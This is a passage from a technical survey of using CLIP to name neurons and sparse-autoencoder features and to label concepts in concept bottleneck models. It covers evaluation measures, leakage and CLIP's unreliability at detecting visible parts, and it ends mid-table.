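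Hidden neurons have no official names to check against, so Oikarinen and Weng asked people to judge the descriptions. They picked 50 random neurons from each of five layers in two networks, 500 in all. Two evaluators looked at the ten images that activated each neuron most and answered whether the description matched them. A "yes" counted as 1, a "maybe" as 0.5 and a "no" as 0.

The average was 0.655, which the paper describes as a good match for 65.5% of the neurons. But a "maybe" counts as half a point, so the share with a clear "yes" must be lower. The average also varied by layer. It was about 0.81 for the first layer of both networks, but only 0.41 for one of the middle layers.

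In a larger study, paid online raters gave the names an average score of 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5. They were fairly generous, giving even random words 2.61, so the gap between the two scores is more informative than the 3.57 alone.

Judging a name by the top ten images also favours the method, because CLIP-Dissect chose the name to fit those images. When Oikarinen and Weng sampled from a wider range, the names mostly fit the top 0.1% of images, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to them. Colour names fit the wider range better than object names did, perhaps because the probe images contain far more red things than, for example, snorkels.

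Another test doesn't depend on the top images. For each photo, it takes the neuron in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the predicted class and uses only that neuron's name to guess the class. The guess was correct for 10.3% of photos with CLIP-Dissect's names, 3.4% with Network Dissection's and 2.3% with MILAN's. Even perfect names wouldn't reach 100%, because a neuron that contributes to "zebra" may respond to stripes rather than zebras.

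CLIP-Dissect can name a neuron after the subject of a photo when the neuron detects only a simple feature, such as a color. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, it gave the name "zebra" to a neuron that probably just detected stripes, and "underwater" to one that probably detected blue. It completely missed that a third neuron responded to white backgrounds. A first-layer neuron responds to a patch a few pixels wide, but CLIP scores the whole photo. If most of the finely striped photos in the pool show zebras, "zebra" will fit them better than "stripes".

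Showing CLIP only the relevant part of each photo can reduce this problem. In *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts*, Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2024) used SoftWPMI to name concept vectors that an algorithm had found without labels. They cropped each top image to the region where the vector's concept was strongest. For one vector in an early layer, cropping changed the name from "underwater" to "blue", and for another from "insects" to "verde", the Spanish and Italian word for green.

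In a test with vectors for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, most names were right or close, such as "aircraft" for airplanes and "sailing" for ships, but the vector for frogs was named "mating".

### Naming things that aren't in the pictures

The 46.2% for CIFAR-100 images in the table above is surprising, because most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes don't occur in CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has no pictures of birds or dogs, yet CLIP-Dissect gave the correct species for 22 of the 59 neurons that detect birds and the correct breed for 46 of the 118 that detect dogs. Random guesses from the 1,000 class names would usually get all 177 neurons wrong.

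CLIP-Dissect used pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs to name the neurons for the little blue heron and the great white heron. A likely explanation is that a long-necked dinosaur slightly resembles a heron, so its picture activates the heron neuron a little more than most pictures do and also gets a slightly higher CLIP score for "great white heron". Both values may be low, but CLIP-Dissect matches a neuron to a name based on whether they rise and fall together.

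This makes naming more robust, because the probe images don't have to cover everything the target model has learned. Network Dissection can't name a neuron after a concept that is missing from the images, because the neuron's overlap with that concept is always zero.

The same finding shows a risk in using CLIP to build a concept dataset. If we ranked CIFAR-100 images for "great white heron" and took the top 100 as positives, none of them would show a heron. Their scores would still reflect features associated with herons, such as a long neck or a watery background.

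### Checking a name with generated images

If a neuron responds to stripes, new pictures of striped things should activate it. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer et al., 2024) turns this into an automatic test. It gives the neuron's name to an image generator, runs the generated images through the target model, and compares the neuron's activations with those on ordinary control photos.

CoSy reports two numbers. One is the AUC (the AUROC from the test of Text2Concept), here the probability that a random generated image activates the neuron more than a random control photo. The other is the mean activation difference,

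$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_0}{s_0}$$

where $\bar{a}_1$ and $\bar{a}_0$ are the average activations on the generated and control images, and $s_0$ is the standard deviation on the control images.

Kopf and colleagues first checked the test on output neurons. The correct class names got an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, depending on the network, and random names got 0.44 to 0.49. In the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's names scored 0.95 and MILAN's scored 0.44, which is no better than chance. INVERT scored 0.96, but this measure favours it because it chooses the label with the highest AUC from an annotated dataset. On a vision transformer, CLIP-Dissect's score fell to 0.78. All the methods did worse in earlier layers.

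A name can fail this test because the generator can't draw it, and Kopf and colleagues mention abstract descriptions such as "white objects" as an example. A name can also pass when it is too narrow. If a neuron responds to all animals and we call it "zebra", generated zebras will activate it far more than most control photos do, so the AUC will be close to 1. The test doesn't show that dogs would have scored just as high.

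Looking only at a neuron's top images has the opposite weakness. If a neuron responds only to zebras, "animal" is too general a name, but it is true of every top image. CLIP-Dissect's evaluators could answer "maybe" when a name was too general, but only if they noticed.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests for such weaknesses by putting 19 evaluation methods into one framework and applying two checks. One check removes correct labels from a concept and the other adds incorrect ones. A good measure should give a worse score in both cases. AUC, MAD and measures that use only highly activating images all fail at least one check, and the paper concludes that none of them is enough on its own.

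### Methods that propose and test names

Newer methods use generated images while searching for a name. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, first set aside neurons whose highest activations aren't much above their median. For each remaining neuron, they crop the top 20 images to the active region and group similar crops. CLIP then supplies two names per group, so a neuron that responds to several things can have several names. They then generate images for each name and measure how reliably these images activate the neuron. For one neuron, "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26, so they rejected the second name.

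In the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, the new method's names had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect using the same 3,000 words. This comparison favours the new method, which uses the same kind of test to reject bad names. On the output layer, where the right names are known, the two methods were almost equal. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from checking the names rather than from better matching by CLIP.

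*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) finds names without CLIP. It starts with ImageNet's class names and scores each one by how strongly it activates the neuron. A language model uses these scores to propose a new name, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the name's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general name that sums up the best three. For one neuron, the search moved from "pool table" and "dumbbell" to "weightlifting". On average, the language model proposed the final name for 25% of neurons, and the other 75% kept a name from the original list.

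Zaigrajew and colleagues compared four methods on 100 neurons in each of six networks. The fourth, Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), captions crops of the top images and has a language model summarise the captions. The last column gives the correlation between the neuron's activations over a whole dataset and the SigLIP similarity of each image to the name.

| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
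| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| DnD | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

LINE comes first on all three measures. Its lead on the first two is partly due to LINE and CoSy using the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its CoSy scores dropped but stayed above those of the other methods. The third measure, the correlation, needs no generated images, but it relies on a model that may share CLIP's errors.

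The ranking of the other methods depends on the measure. DnD has the lowest AUC but a much higher correlation than CLIP-Dissect, even though a software bug affected its results on two of the six networks. Zaigrajew and colleagues blame DnD's low AUC on cropping, which they say produces misleading pictures and overly broad descriptions such as "various perched creatures". A broad name might do better on the correlation, which covers all of the neuron's activations. This would fit the weakness of AUC described above, that a narrow name can score well without covering everything the neuron responds to.

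All four correlations are also very low. This may be partly because most photos in a dataset have nothing to do with a given name, so their similarities to it are mainly noise. But the low correlations also suggest that even a good short name is little help in predicting a neuron's activation on an ordinary photo.

### Naming the features of sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no single name fits them. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations, hoping that each of its features (the directions in its dictionary) stands for one concept. These features still need names, which CLIP-Dissect can provide by treating each feature as a neuron.

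In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) used CLIP-Dissect to name 65,536 features of a CLIP image encoder. CLIP-Dissect is fast enough to name that many. It named all the neurons in five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. LINE would have to generate over three million images to name the same features.

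Kulkarni and colleagues measured how interpretable a feature was by the CLIP-Dissect score of its best name. They also tested whether the feature could steer a vision-language model by showing the model a blank white image, setting the feature to a high value, and asking for a one-word description. If the feature's name was "dog" and the model answered "dog" or something similar, they counted the feature as steerable.

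Only 19% of the features were above average in both interpretability and steerability. The cut-offs are averages, so the other 81% are not necessarily useless. The two measures are only weakly related. About 39% of features were above average in interpretability and 44% in steerability, so we would expect 17% to be above average in both if the two were unrelated. A high CLIP-Dissect score is therefore a poor predictor of whether changing the feature will produce the named concept. A wrong name can also make a feature look unsteerable, because the test compares the model's answer with the name.

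Kulkarni and colleagues then found that 96% of Broden's 1,197 concepts and 28% of the 20,000 common words appeared as the name of at least one feature. They conclude that the autoencoder lacks many concepts that users might want. Both counts are hard to interpret. CLIP-Dissect gives every feature a name, however poor the fit, so with about 55 features per Broden concept, high coverage is easy to reach unless the count leaves out weak matches. On the longer list, "dog", "dogs" and "canine" can fit the same features, so a word may be missing only because a synonym matched better.

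*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids the separate naming step by training a new CLIP model whose embeddings are already sparse. The model expands the embedding to 55,296 dimensions and sets negative values to zero. Captions and photos then activate the same features, so the words that activate a feature most can serve as its name. This often fails with an ordinary sparse autoencoder because many of its features are active only for images or only for text. The new model classified photos about as well as a standard CLIP model trained on the same data, but was slightly worse at matching photos with captions. But the approach can't name the neurons of an existing classifier.

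Someone who wants to remove stripes from a model's output already knows the concept and needs to find its features. Searching a list of feature names for "striped" may turn up nothing, or only one of several features that matter. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) starts from the concept and searches for its features in an image generator. A segmentation model marks where the concept appears in generated pictures, and the method ranks features by how much more active they are in those regions than in regions marked for other concepts. It then looks for the smallest set of features, up to 64, that separates the inside of the marked regions from the outside at least 95% as accurately as all the features together.

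## Can CLIP scores replace human concept labels in a concept bottleneck model?

The bird CBM of Koh and colleagues needed a human label for every concept on every image. CLIP can instead compute a similarity score for each image-concept pair, without annotators. These scores are good enough to train an accurate classifier, but its concepts often don't match their names.

A human label is 0 or 1, whereas a CLIP score is a number like 0.27. A researcher could use a cut-off to turn the scores into yes-or-no labels, but no single cut-off suits all concepts. The researcher could instead avoid cut-offs by keeping the scores and training a neuron for each concept, so that its activations rise and fall with that concept's scores across the images. Some CBMs, such as LaBo, skip this training and feed CLIP's scores directly into the final classifier, but then the target model has to be CLIP.

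### Label-free CBM

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trained one neuron per concept on CLIP's scores for that concept across images. Their method, Label-free CBM (LF-CBM), keeps an existing network fixed up to its last hidden layer, then adds a layer of these concept neurons and a final layer that computes the class from them.

The concept terms come from the language model GPT-3. For each class, a program asks GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. For "goldfish", the features included "bright orange color" and "a long, flowing tail". The program runs each prompt twice and pools the answers, which then go through five filters. The table shows what the filters removed from a list of 177 terms for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles.

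| Filter | Removes a term if | Removed for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | 3, such as "feline features (e.g., whiskers, ears)" |
| Similarity to classes | its similarity to a class name is above 0.85 | 10, such as "a cat" and "vehicle" |
| Similarity to other terms | its similarity to a term already on the list is above 0.9 | 10, such as "the ocean", because of "the sea" |
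| Presence in the images | its five highest CLIP scores average less than 0.25 | 7, such as "legs" and "passengers" |
| Fit of the trained neuron | the neuron's similarity to CLIP's column is below 0.45 on validation images | 5, such as "a coffee mug" and "a wheel" |

The second and third filters compare texts using both CLIP's text encoder and a separate sentence encoder. Without the second filter, the explanation for classifying a picture as a cat could simply be that it contains a cat.

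The fourth filter is meant to remove concepts that don't occur in the training images, but it removed "legs" from the concepts for CIFAR-10, which has many images of horses and deer. The term probably fails the fixed cut-off because its baseline is low. Oikarinen and colleagues raised the cut-off to 0.26 for birds and 0.28 for ImageNet, but used the same value for all terms within a dataset. The last filter also removed "a wheel" for a dataset that includes cars and trucks, although it kept "four wheels".

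### The cosine-cubed loss

Let $q_j$ be the list of concept neuron $j$'s activations on the $N$ training images, and $P_{:,j}$ the column of CLIP scores for its term. A bar marks standardised values. Training adjusts the weights of the concept layer to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\bar{q}_j^{\,3} \cdot \bar{P}_{:,j}^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar{q}_j^{\,3} \rVert \, \lVert \bar{P}_{:,j}^{\,3} \rVert}$$

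where the cube applies to each entry separately. Each fraction is a cosine similarity between −1 and 1. Because both lists are standardised, the neuron only has to reproduce the pattern of the scores and not their level.

A small example shows what cubing does. Suppose there are 12 images, and the standardised scores for "striped" are 2 for two striped photos, 0 for six other photos and −1 for the remaining four. We can compare two neurons:

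- Neuron A has the value 2 on both striped photos, but its four values of −1 fall on photos where CLIP's score is 0.
- Neuron B matches CLIP's column except that it has 0 on one striped photo and 2 on a photo where CLIP's score is 0.

Without cubing, both neurons have a similarity of 8/12 (0.67), even though A responds to both striped photos and B to only one. Cubing turns each 2 into 8 and leaves 0 and −1 unchanged. This raises A's similarity to 128/132 (0.97) and lowers B's to 68/132 (0.52), which is still above the cut-off of 0.45. The two striped photos account for 128 of the 132 in the denominator, so the order of the ordinary photos hardly matters.

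Cubing also keeps the sign, so very low scores count as much as very high ones. If a term's scores follow a bell curve, the 4.6% of images more than two standard deviations from the mean contribute 26% of the similarity score for a perfect match without cubing and 78% with it. Half of that contribution comes from the lowest-scoring images. The highest-scoring images dominate only if the term's scores have a longer tail at the top, as they may for a rare concept that CLIP recognises well.

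Oikarinen and colleagues needed a differentiable measure for training, which ruled out SoftWPMI, the best measure in CLIP-Dissect. They used cosine-cubed instead, which correctly named the output neurons of an ImageNet model 87.4% of the time, about 8 points less than SoftWPMI.

### A sparse final layer, and its accuracy

The final layer is a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Oikarinen and colleagues set the penalty so that each class kept 25 to 35 concepts. A concept's contribution to a decision is its standardised activation times its weight. The table compares this model with the same network without concepts, using either a sparse or an ordinary final layer.

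| Dataset | LF-CBM | Standard, sparse | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.40% | 82.96% | 88.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.13% | 58.34% | 70.10% |
| CUB (birds) | 74.31% | 75.96% | 76.70% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 43.68% | 38.46% | 48.56% |
| ImageNet | 71.95% | 74.35% | 76.13% |

This was a large step in 2023. Oikarinen and colleagues describe their model as the first CBM to scale to ImageNet, and an earlier CBM had reached only 59.6% on the bird dataset. Stronger target models have since raised accuracy. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (Du, Dou and colleagues, 2025) reports 79.70% on ImageNet for LF-CBM with a ViT-L/14, compared with 72.96% for a sparse standard model.

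People also found the concept neurons fairly convincing. Online raters looked at the ten images that most activated each of the 4,505 neurons in the ImageNet model, and in 76.4% of ratings they agreed that the concept's name fitted. For the hidden neurons of the original ResNet-50, with names from CLIP-Dissect, the figure was 65.2%. Tests on top images don't show whether a neuron responds correctly to ordinary ones.

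### Why accuracy doesn't show that the concepts are right

When Oikarinen and colleagues switched off all the filters on CIFAR-10, the explanations became useless, even though accuracy rose slightly from 86.26% to 86.56%. The three largest weights for "automobile" now belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car", and "a bed" had a small positive weight.

*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) trained several CBMs on the birds with the same 112 attributes and compared their concept predictions with human labels. LF-CBM identified species almost as well as a CBM trained on all the human labels, with an F1 score of 0.67 compared with 0.69. But its average AUROC on the attributes was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, while the human-labelled CBM reached 0.97.

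This can happen because the final layer can combine concept scores in ways unrelated to their names. Suppose the target model has two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the class depends only on $z_1$. If the neuron labeled "striped" computes $z_1 + z_2$ and the one labeled "wooden" computes $z_1 - z_2$, adding them gives $2z_1$. The classifier is then perfectly accurate, and swapping the two names wouldn't change its accuracy.

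Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version for a concept layer with random, untrained weights. Let the target model have $d$ features and the concept layer $k$ neurons. For any linear classifier with weights $w$ on the original features, the best classifier on the random concepts has an expected squared error of at most

$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad E(k) = 0 \quad \text{for } k \ge d$$

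where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. Once there are as many concepts as features, the random layer almost surely loses no information, and the final layer can undo it. LF-CBM's ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts for 2,048 features, so without the sparsity penalty the names would put hardly any constraint on its accuracy.

Random words give a similar result to random weights. Srivastava and colleagues cite earlier work in which randomly chosen concept terms came close to the accuracy of carefully chosen ones as the number of terms grew.

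To make accuracy more informative, they propose limiting the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class. The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5. Their own model, VLG-CBM, gets its labels from an object detector instead of CLIP.

| Target model and data | Random layer | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
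| CLIP ResNet-50, ImageNet | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| ResNet-18 trained on birds, CUB | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

A strict limit on the number of concepts separates trained concepts from random ones on ImageNet, but on the birds the random layer beats LF-CBM by 15 points. The ResNet-18 had already learned to tell these species apart, so even random mixtures of its features carry a lot of information about the species, and the final layer could pick the most useful of 512 mixtures for each class. Even with this limit, then, high accuracy doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful.

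The limit does make explanations more complete. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in an LF-CBM trained without the limit, 49% of its decisions on the bird images changed, so someone who saw only those five concepts would have missed much of what determined those decisions.

### Class information in concept scores

Leakage means that a concept's score carries information about the class that isn't part of the concept. For example, CLIP's score for "necktie" may be higher for men than for women even when nobody is wearing a tie. A correct yes-or-no label would be "no" for all of them, but a graded score can preserve the difference. A neuron trained on such scores learns this difference, and the final layer can use it to predict gender.

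Human labels don't fully prevent leakage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes findings that training the concepts and classes together causes considerable leakage, even when the concepts are explicitly decorrelated. LF-CBM trains its layers sequentially, but Srivastava and colleagues note that leakage also occurs with sequential training.

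Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measured leakage by starting with the concepts that should be least useful. They sorted the $k$ concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, they trained one classifier on the model's scores for the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the true labels for the same concepts. If the scores predict the class better than the true labels do, they must contain something extra. With $g_\ell$ as the difference between the two F1 scores and $F_\ell$ as the F1 score from the true labels,

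$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell} \max(g_\ell, 0)}{1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell} F_\ell}$$

The result is 0 if the scores never do better than the true labels and 1 if they leak as much as possible.

On Shapes3D, where the task was to spot a red pill-shaped object in computer-generated pictures, LF-CBM scored 0.64 and a human-labelled CBM scored 0.18. On CelebA, where the models predicted a celebrity's gender from 39 other attributes, LF-CBM scored 0.53 and the human-labelled CBM 0.41. On the birds, the scores were only 0.01 and 0.10.

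The low score on the birds is hard to reconcile with LF-CBM predicting attributes poorly but species well. The score is possibly low because the measure counts only the information that the concept scores add beyond the true labels. If the true attributes already identify most species, the concept scores can add little, so a model can replace the attributes with other information about the species and still get a low score.

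### Labels from object detectors

VLG-CBM replaces CLIP's scores with the output of Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector. The detector takes an image and a phrase such as "black and white wings", draws boxes around the matching regions, and gives each box a confidence value. A concept is labeled 1 for an image if it has a box with confidence above 0.15, and 0 otherwise. VLG-CBM drops concepts that never get a box, which should remove those that aren't visible, such as "loud music" from LF-CBM's list. It also crops images to individual boxes and trains on each crop with only that box's concept as the label, which makes it harder for the concept's neuron to rely on the background.

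VLG-CBM is more accurate at a low NEC, and its explanations are easier to read. On the bird images, 23% of the top five contributions in LF-CBM came from concepts that the model predicted to be absent, such as "NOT long, blue-gray wings", compared with 0.56% in VLG-CBM.

The detector makes mistakes too. Srivastava and colleagues compared its labels with human labels on the bird dataset and found an average precision of 0.72 and recall of 0.97, so more than a quarter of its positive labels were wrong. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 left precision at about 0.71 and lowered recall from 0.99 to 0.87, so the false detections apparently had about the same confidence scores as the correct ones. Debole and colleagues report a precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.90 for the same detector and dataset, so these figures depend heavily on how the test is set up.

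A less obvious problem is that the program runs the detector only on the concepts that the language model listed for the image's own class. This saves a lot of computation, but every other concept is automatically labeled 0. If "striped" is on the list for "zebra" but not for "shirt", all striped shirts are labeled as not striped. The labels then partly encode the class, which makes leakage more likely. On CelebA, VLG-CBM had a leakage score of 0.92, much higher than LF-CBM's. On Shapes3D it scored only 0.06, but its concepts contained so little information that its class predictions were almost random.

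*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a different detector, OWLv2, and also checks each image only for the concepts of its class. Its main change is to remove the final linear layer, the part that lets a model succeed with meaningless concepts. Instead, a second concept layer turns each class name into concept scores, and the model multiplies these by the image's concept scores and adds up only the largest products, so a new class needs only a name. For the text layer, the paper keeps the cosine-cubed measure but takes its targets from a sentence encoder instead of CLIP.

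At an NEC of 5, the model averaged 71.08% accuracy over four datasets, 2.48 points above VLG-CBM. It scored 3.94 points below ordinary CLIP after training on the target dataset and 9.84 points below on datasets it hadn't trained on. However, Shi and colleagues train the concepts and the classification together, which earlier work linked to leakage.

### Doing without CLIP or a detector

Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that CLIP's labels pass CLIP's biases on to the target model, such as its tendency to go by words written in a picture. They use only the target model's own predictions and the names of its classes. A small network learns to map an image's features into the space of an ordinary text encoder, so that the similarities to the class names reproduce the classifier's original probabilities. If $\tilde{f}$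 is the mapped image, $c_j$ the text embedding of concept $j$ and $u_k$ that of class $k$, the new score for the class is

$$s_k = \sum_j (\tilde{f} \cdot c_j)(c_j \cdot u_k)$$

The first factor is the concept's activation and the second is its weight, so the final layer needs no training. The mapping lowers accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points on average; for a ResNet-50, accuracy drops from 76.13% to 75.80%. Sammani and colleagues report that the finished CBMs are more accurate than CLIP-based ones.

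Like Text2Concept, this method can attribute a concept to a classifier that doesn't represent it. The risk is probably greater here, because the mapping doesn't learn from images what stripes look like. A zebra photo scores high on "striped" because the mapping puts it near "zebra" and the text encoder puts "striped" near "zebra". The concepts may then describe what people associate with the predicted class more than what is in the picture.

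### Recent models that still use CLIP scores

Researchers still use CLIP scores because the scores are easy to obtain and work with any list of terms. Du and colleagues train their concept layer on CLIP scores with the cosine-cubed loss, as in LF-CBM. A second network then computes the class weights from the concepts' text embeddings, so users can replace the whole list of concepts without retraining everything. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, this method reached 66.34% accuracy, compared with 66.03% for LF-CBM.

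Ozdemir and colleagues' CLIP-based model takes its concept terms from LF-CBM's lists. It is trained both to keep each concept close to its text embedding and to reproduce CLIP's class predictions. Giving the second goal 100 times as much weight raised accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet only from 69.9% to 70.6%, but brought unrelated concepts into the explanations.

### Adding a few human labels

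Oikarinen and colleagues themselves recommend using human labels, where they exist, for specialised fields such as medicine, because CLIP may not recognise the concepts. Debole and colleagues tested how many labels are needed, using human labels for 340 images per dataset, or between 0.7% and 7% of the training images. The table gives the average AUROC of the concept predictions on new images. "Derma" is a set of skin-lesion photos, and VH-CBM is their proposed method.

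| Dataset | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM | Ordinary CBM, 340 images | VH-CBM, 340 images | Ordinary CBM, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Derma | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| CUB | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Even an ordinary CBM trained on 340 labelled images predicted the concepts better than LF-CBM on all four datasets. This comparison favours the models trained on human labels, since their training and test labels come from the same source. Labelling 112 attributes in each of 340 bird images still requires about 38,000 labels, which is feasible for one dataset but not for thousands of concepts.

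VH-CBM uses CLIP without its text encoder. It predicts a concept for a new image from the labelled images near it in CLIP's image space, using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates each prediction's uncertainty. Its success suggests that CLIP's image embeddings contain much of the information about a concept that comparing them with a word doesn't capture. The method doesn't require CLIP, though. With embeddings from DINOv3, a vision model trained without text, the AUROC rose to 0.94 on the birds and 0.92 on the skin lesions.

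## How often is a CLIP match correct?

CLIP is fairly reliable at recognising kinds of objects, but much less reliable at telling whether a particular part or property is visible. Its average scores are almost identical for photos of the same kind of object with and without a given part. The choice of measure also affects how reliable CLIP appears.

### Ways to measure a correct match

Precision at $k$ covers only a term's $k$ highest-scoring images, so it matters when those images become the positive set for a CAV. AUROC covers all the images, so it matters when every image needs a score, as in LF-CBM. Best-term accuracy is the share of images whose highest-scoring term is correct, and papers usually report it as CLIP's classification accuracy.

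A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Suppose the scores of images with and without a concept follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an AUROC of 0.95. If 5,000 of 50,000 images show the concept, nearly all of the 50 highest-scoring images are correct. If only 50 images show it, about 10 of the top 50 are correct, even though the AUROC is still 0.95.

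Precision at 100 can also be perfect when the AUROC is close to chance. Suppose 5,000 images contain stripes, but only the 200 in which stripes fill the frame score higher than everything else. The other 4,800 score like images without stripes. The top 100 images then all contain stripes, but the AUROC is 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.52.

Best-term accuracy can differ from both, because it compares one image's scores across terms instead of one term's scores across images. If "outdoors" tends to score high on every image, it can be the best term for many indoor photos even though its highest scores still go to outdoor photos. CLIP's accuracy as a classifier is therefore weak evidence about the images it would choose for a concept.

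### The same kind of object, with and without the concept

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether a high score means that a concept is visible or only that it goes with the subject of the photo. Each test used two classes and a concept that belongs to only one of them, such as the Ford Model T, the turnstile and "wheel". They compared the average score for "wheel" on three sets of photos:

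- Model Ts with a visible wheel
- Model Ts without a visible wheel
- turnstiles

They ran ten such tests on ImageNet, ten on the CUB bird photos and nine on MonumAI, a collection of 908 photos of monuments with labelled features such as lobed arches. For each test, they drew the photos at random ten times. The table gives the average scores, which appear to be cosines multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Same class, concept present | Same class, concept absent | Other class | Failure rate |
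|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

CLIP's concept scores depend more on an image's class than on whether the image shows the concept. On ImageNet, photos of the right class without the concept score 4.36 points higher than photos of the other class. Showing the concept adds only 0.17 points more, and on the bird photos it adds nothing. Kazmierczak and colleagues call this concept hallucination, because the score indicates a concept that the image suggests only through its context.

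A comparison fails when the photos without the concept have a higher average score than the photos with it. Random scores would fail half of the time, so a failure rate of 0.40 is slightly better than chance. Each comparison is between averages over sets of photos, so this rate doesn't mean that 40% of CLIP's labels are wrong. It could mean that every concept fails in four draws out of ten, or that four concepts in ten always fail.

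The results for single photos were similar. Among photos of the right class, the AUROC for separating those with the concept from those without it was 0.550 on MonumAI, 0.495 on ImageNet and 0.485 on CUB.

This is close to the hardest possible comparison. Ranking a mixed pool for "wheel" is easier because it mostly requires telling vehicles from things like goldfish and turnstiles, which CLIP does well. Suppose the pool has 50 photos of Model Ts, 45 of them with a visible wheel, and no other vehicles. If CLIP ranks all 50 first but can't tell which ones show a wheel, precision at 50 is still 90%. But if we used the five lowest-ranked Model Ts as hard negatives, four or five of them would probably show wheels.

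So the test matters most for hard negatives and for labelling every image in a dataset. It also matters for positives when the concept is often hidden. If only half of the Model T photos showed a wheel, precision at 50 would fall to 50%.

Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that the test's photos without the concept include many more close-ups than the photos with it, which tends to raise those photos' scores. This could hide a small effect of the concept.

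The bird labels are also doubtful because they come from a detector, Grounding DINO, rather than people. One of the concepts is "brown or grayish body" for the whip-poor-will, a bird that always has one. If the detector found no such body in a photo, the bird was probably partly hidden or the detector missed it. So the CUB result may partly be a comparison of photos where the detector found a feature with photos where it missed one. ImageNet and MonumAI have annotations for parts and features, so their results are stronger evidence.

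### Comparisons with labelled attributes

In *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues compared CLIP's concept scores with the labels in three datasets with expert-defined concepts. They used a ViT-B/16 model from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They also trained a linear classifier to predict the class from these scores.

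| Dataset | Number of concepts | Concept accuracy | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 312 | 24.43% | 75.84% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 85 | 49.02% | 90.14% |
| RIVAL10 (everyday objects and animals) | 18 | 58.85% | 95.63% |

The classifier did well on all three datasets even though the concept scores often disagreed with the labels. This fits the earlier finding that a final layer can use concept scores in ways unrelated to the concepts' names. In an extreme case, *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports over 85% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet using random strings such as "yeoxs", or terms from Roman law, as concepts.

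The concept accuracy of 24% on the birds is hard to interpret. If each label is a yes or a no, random guessing would be right half the time, and always answering "absent" would do even better, since most of the 312 attributes are absent from any one photo. Selvaraj and colleagues don't explain how they turned the scores into answers. They may have used a cut-off that too many scores exceeded, or counted how many of an image's true attributes were among its highest-scoring ones. The figures are more useful for comparing datasets than as an error rate for CLIP.

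Some AwA2 concepts, such as "smelly" and "fast", aren't visible in a photo, so an image model could score them reliably only by recognising the animal.

Debole and colleagues compared labels from CLIP and from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with the datasets' own labels. They measured precision and recall, which separate false positives from missed concepts.

| Dataset | CLIP precision | CLIP recall | LLaVA precision | LLaVA recall |
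|---|---|---|---|---|
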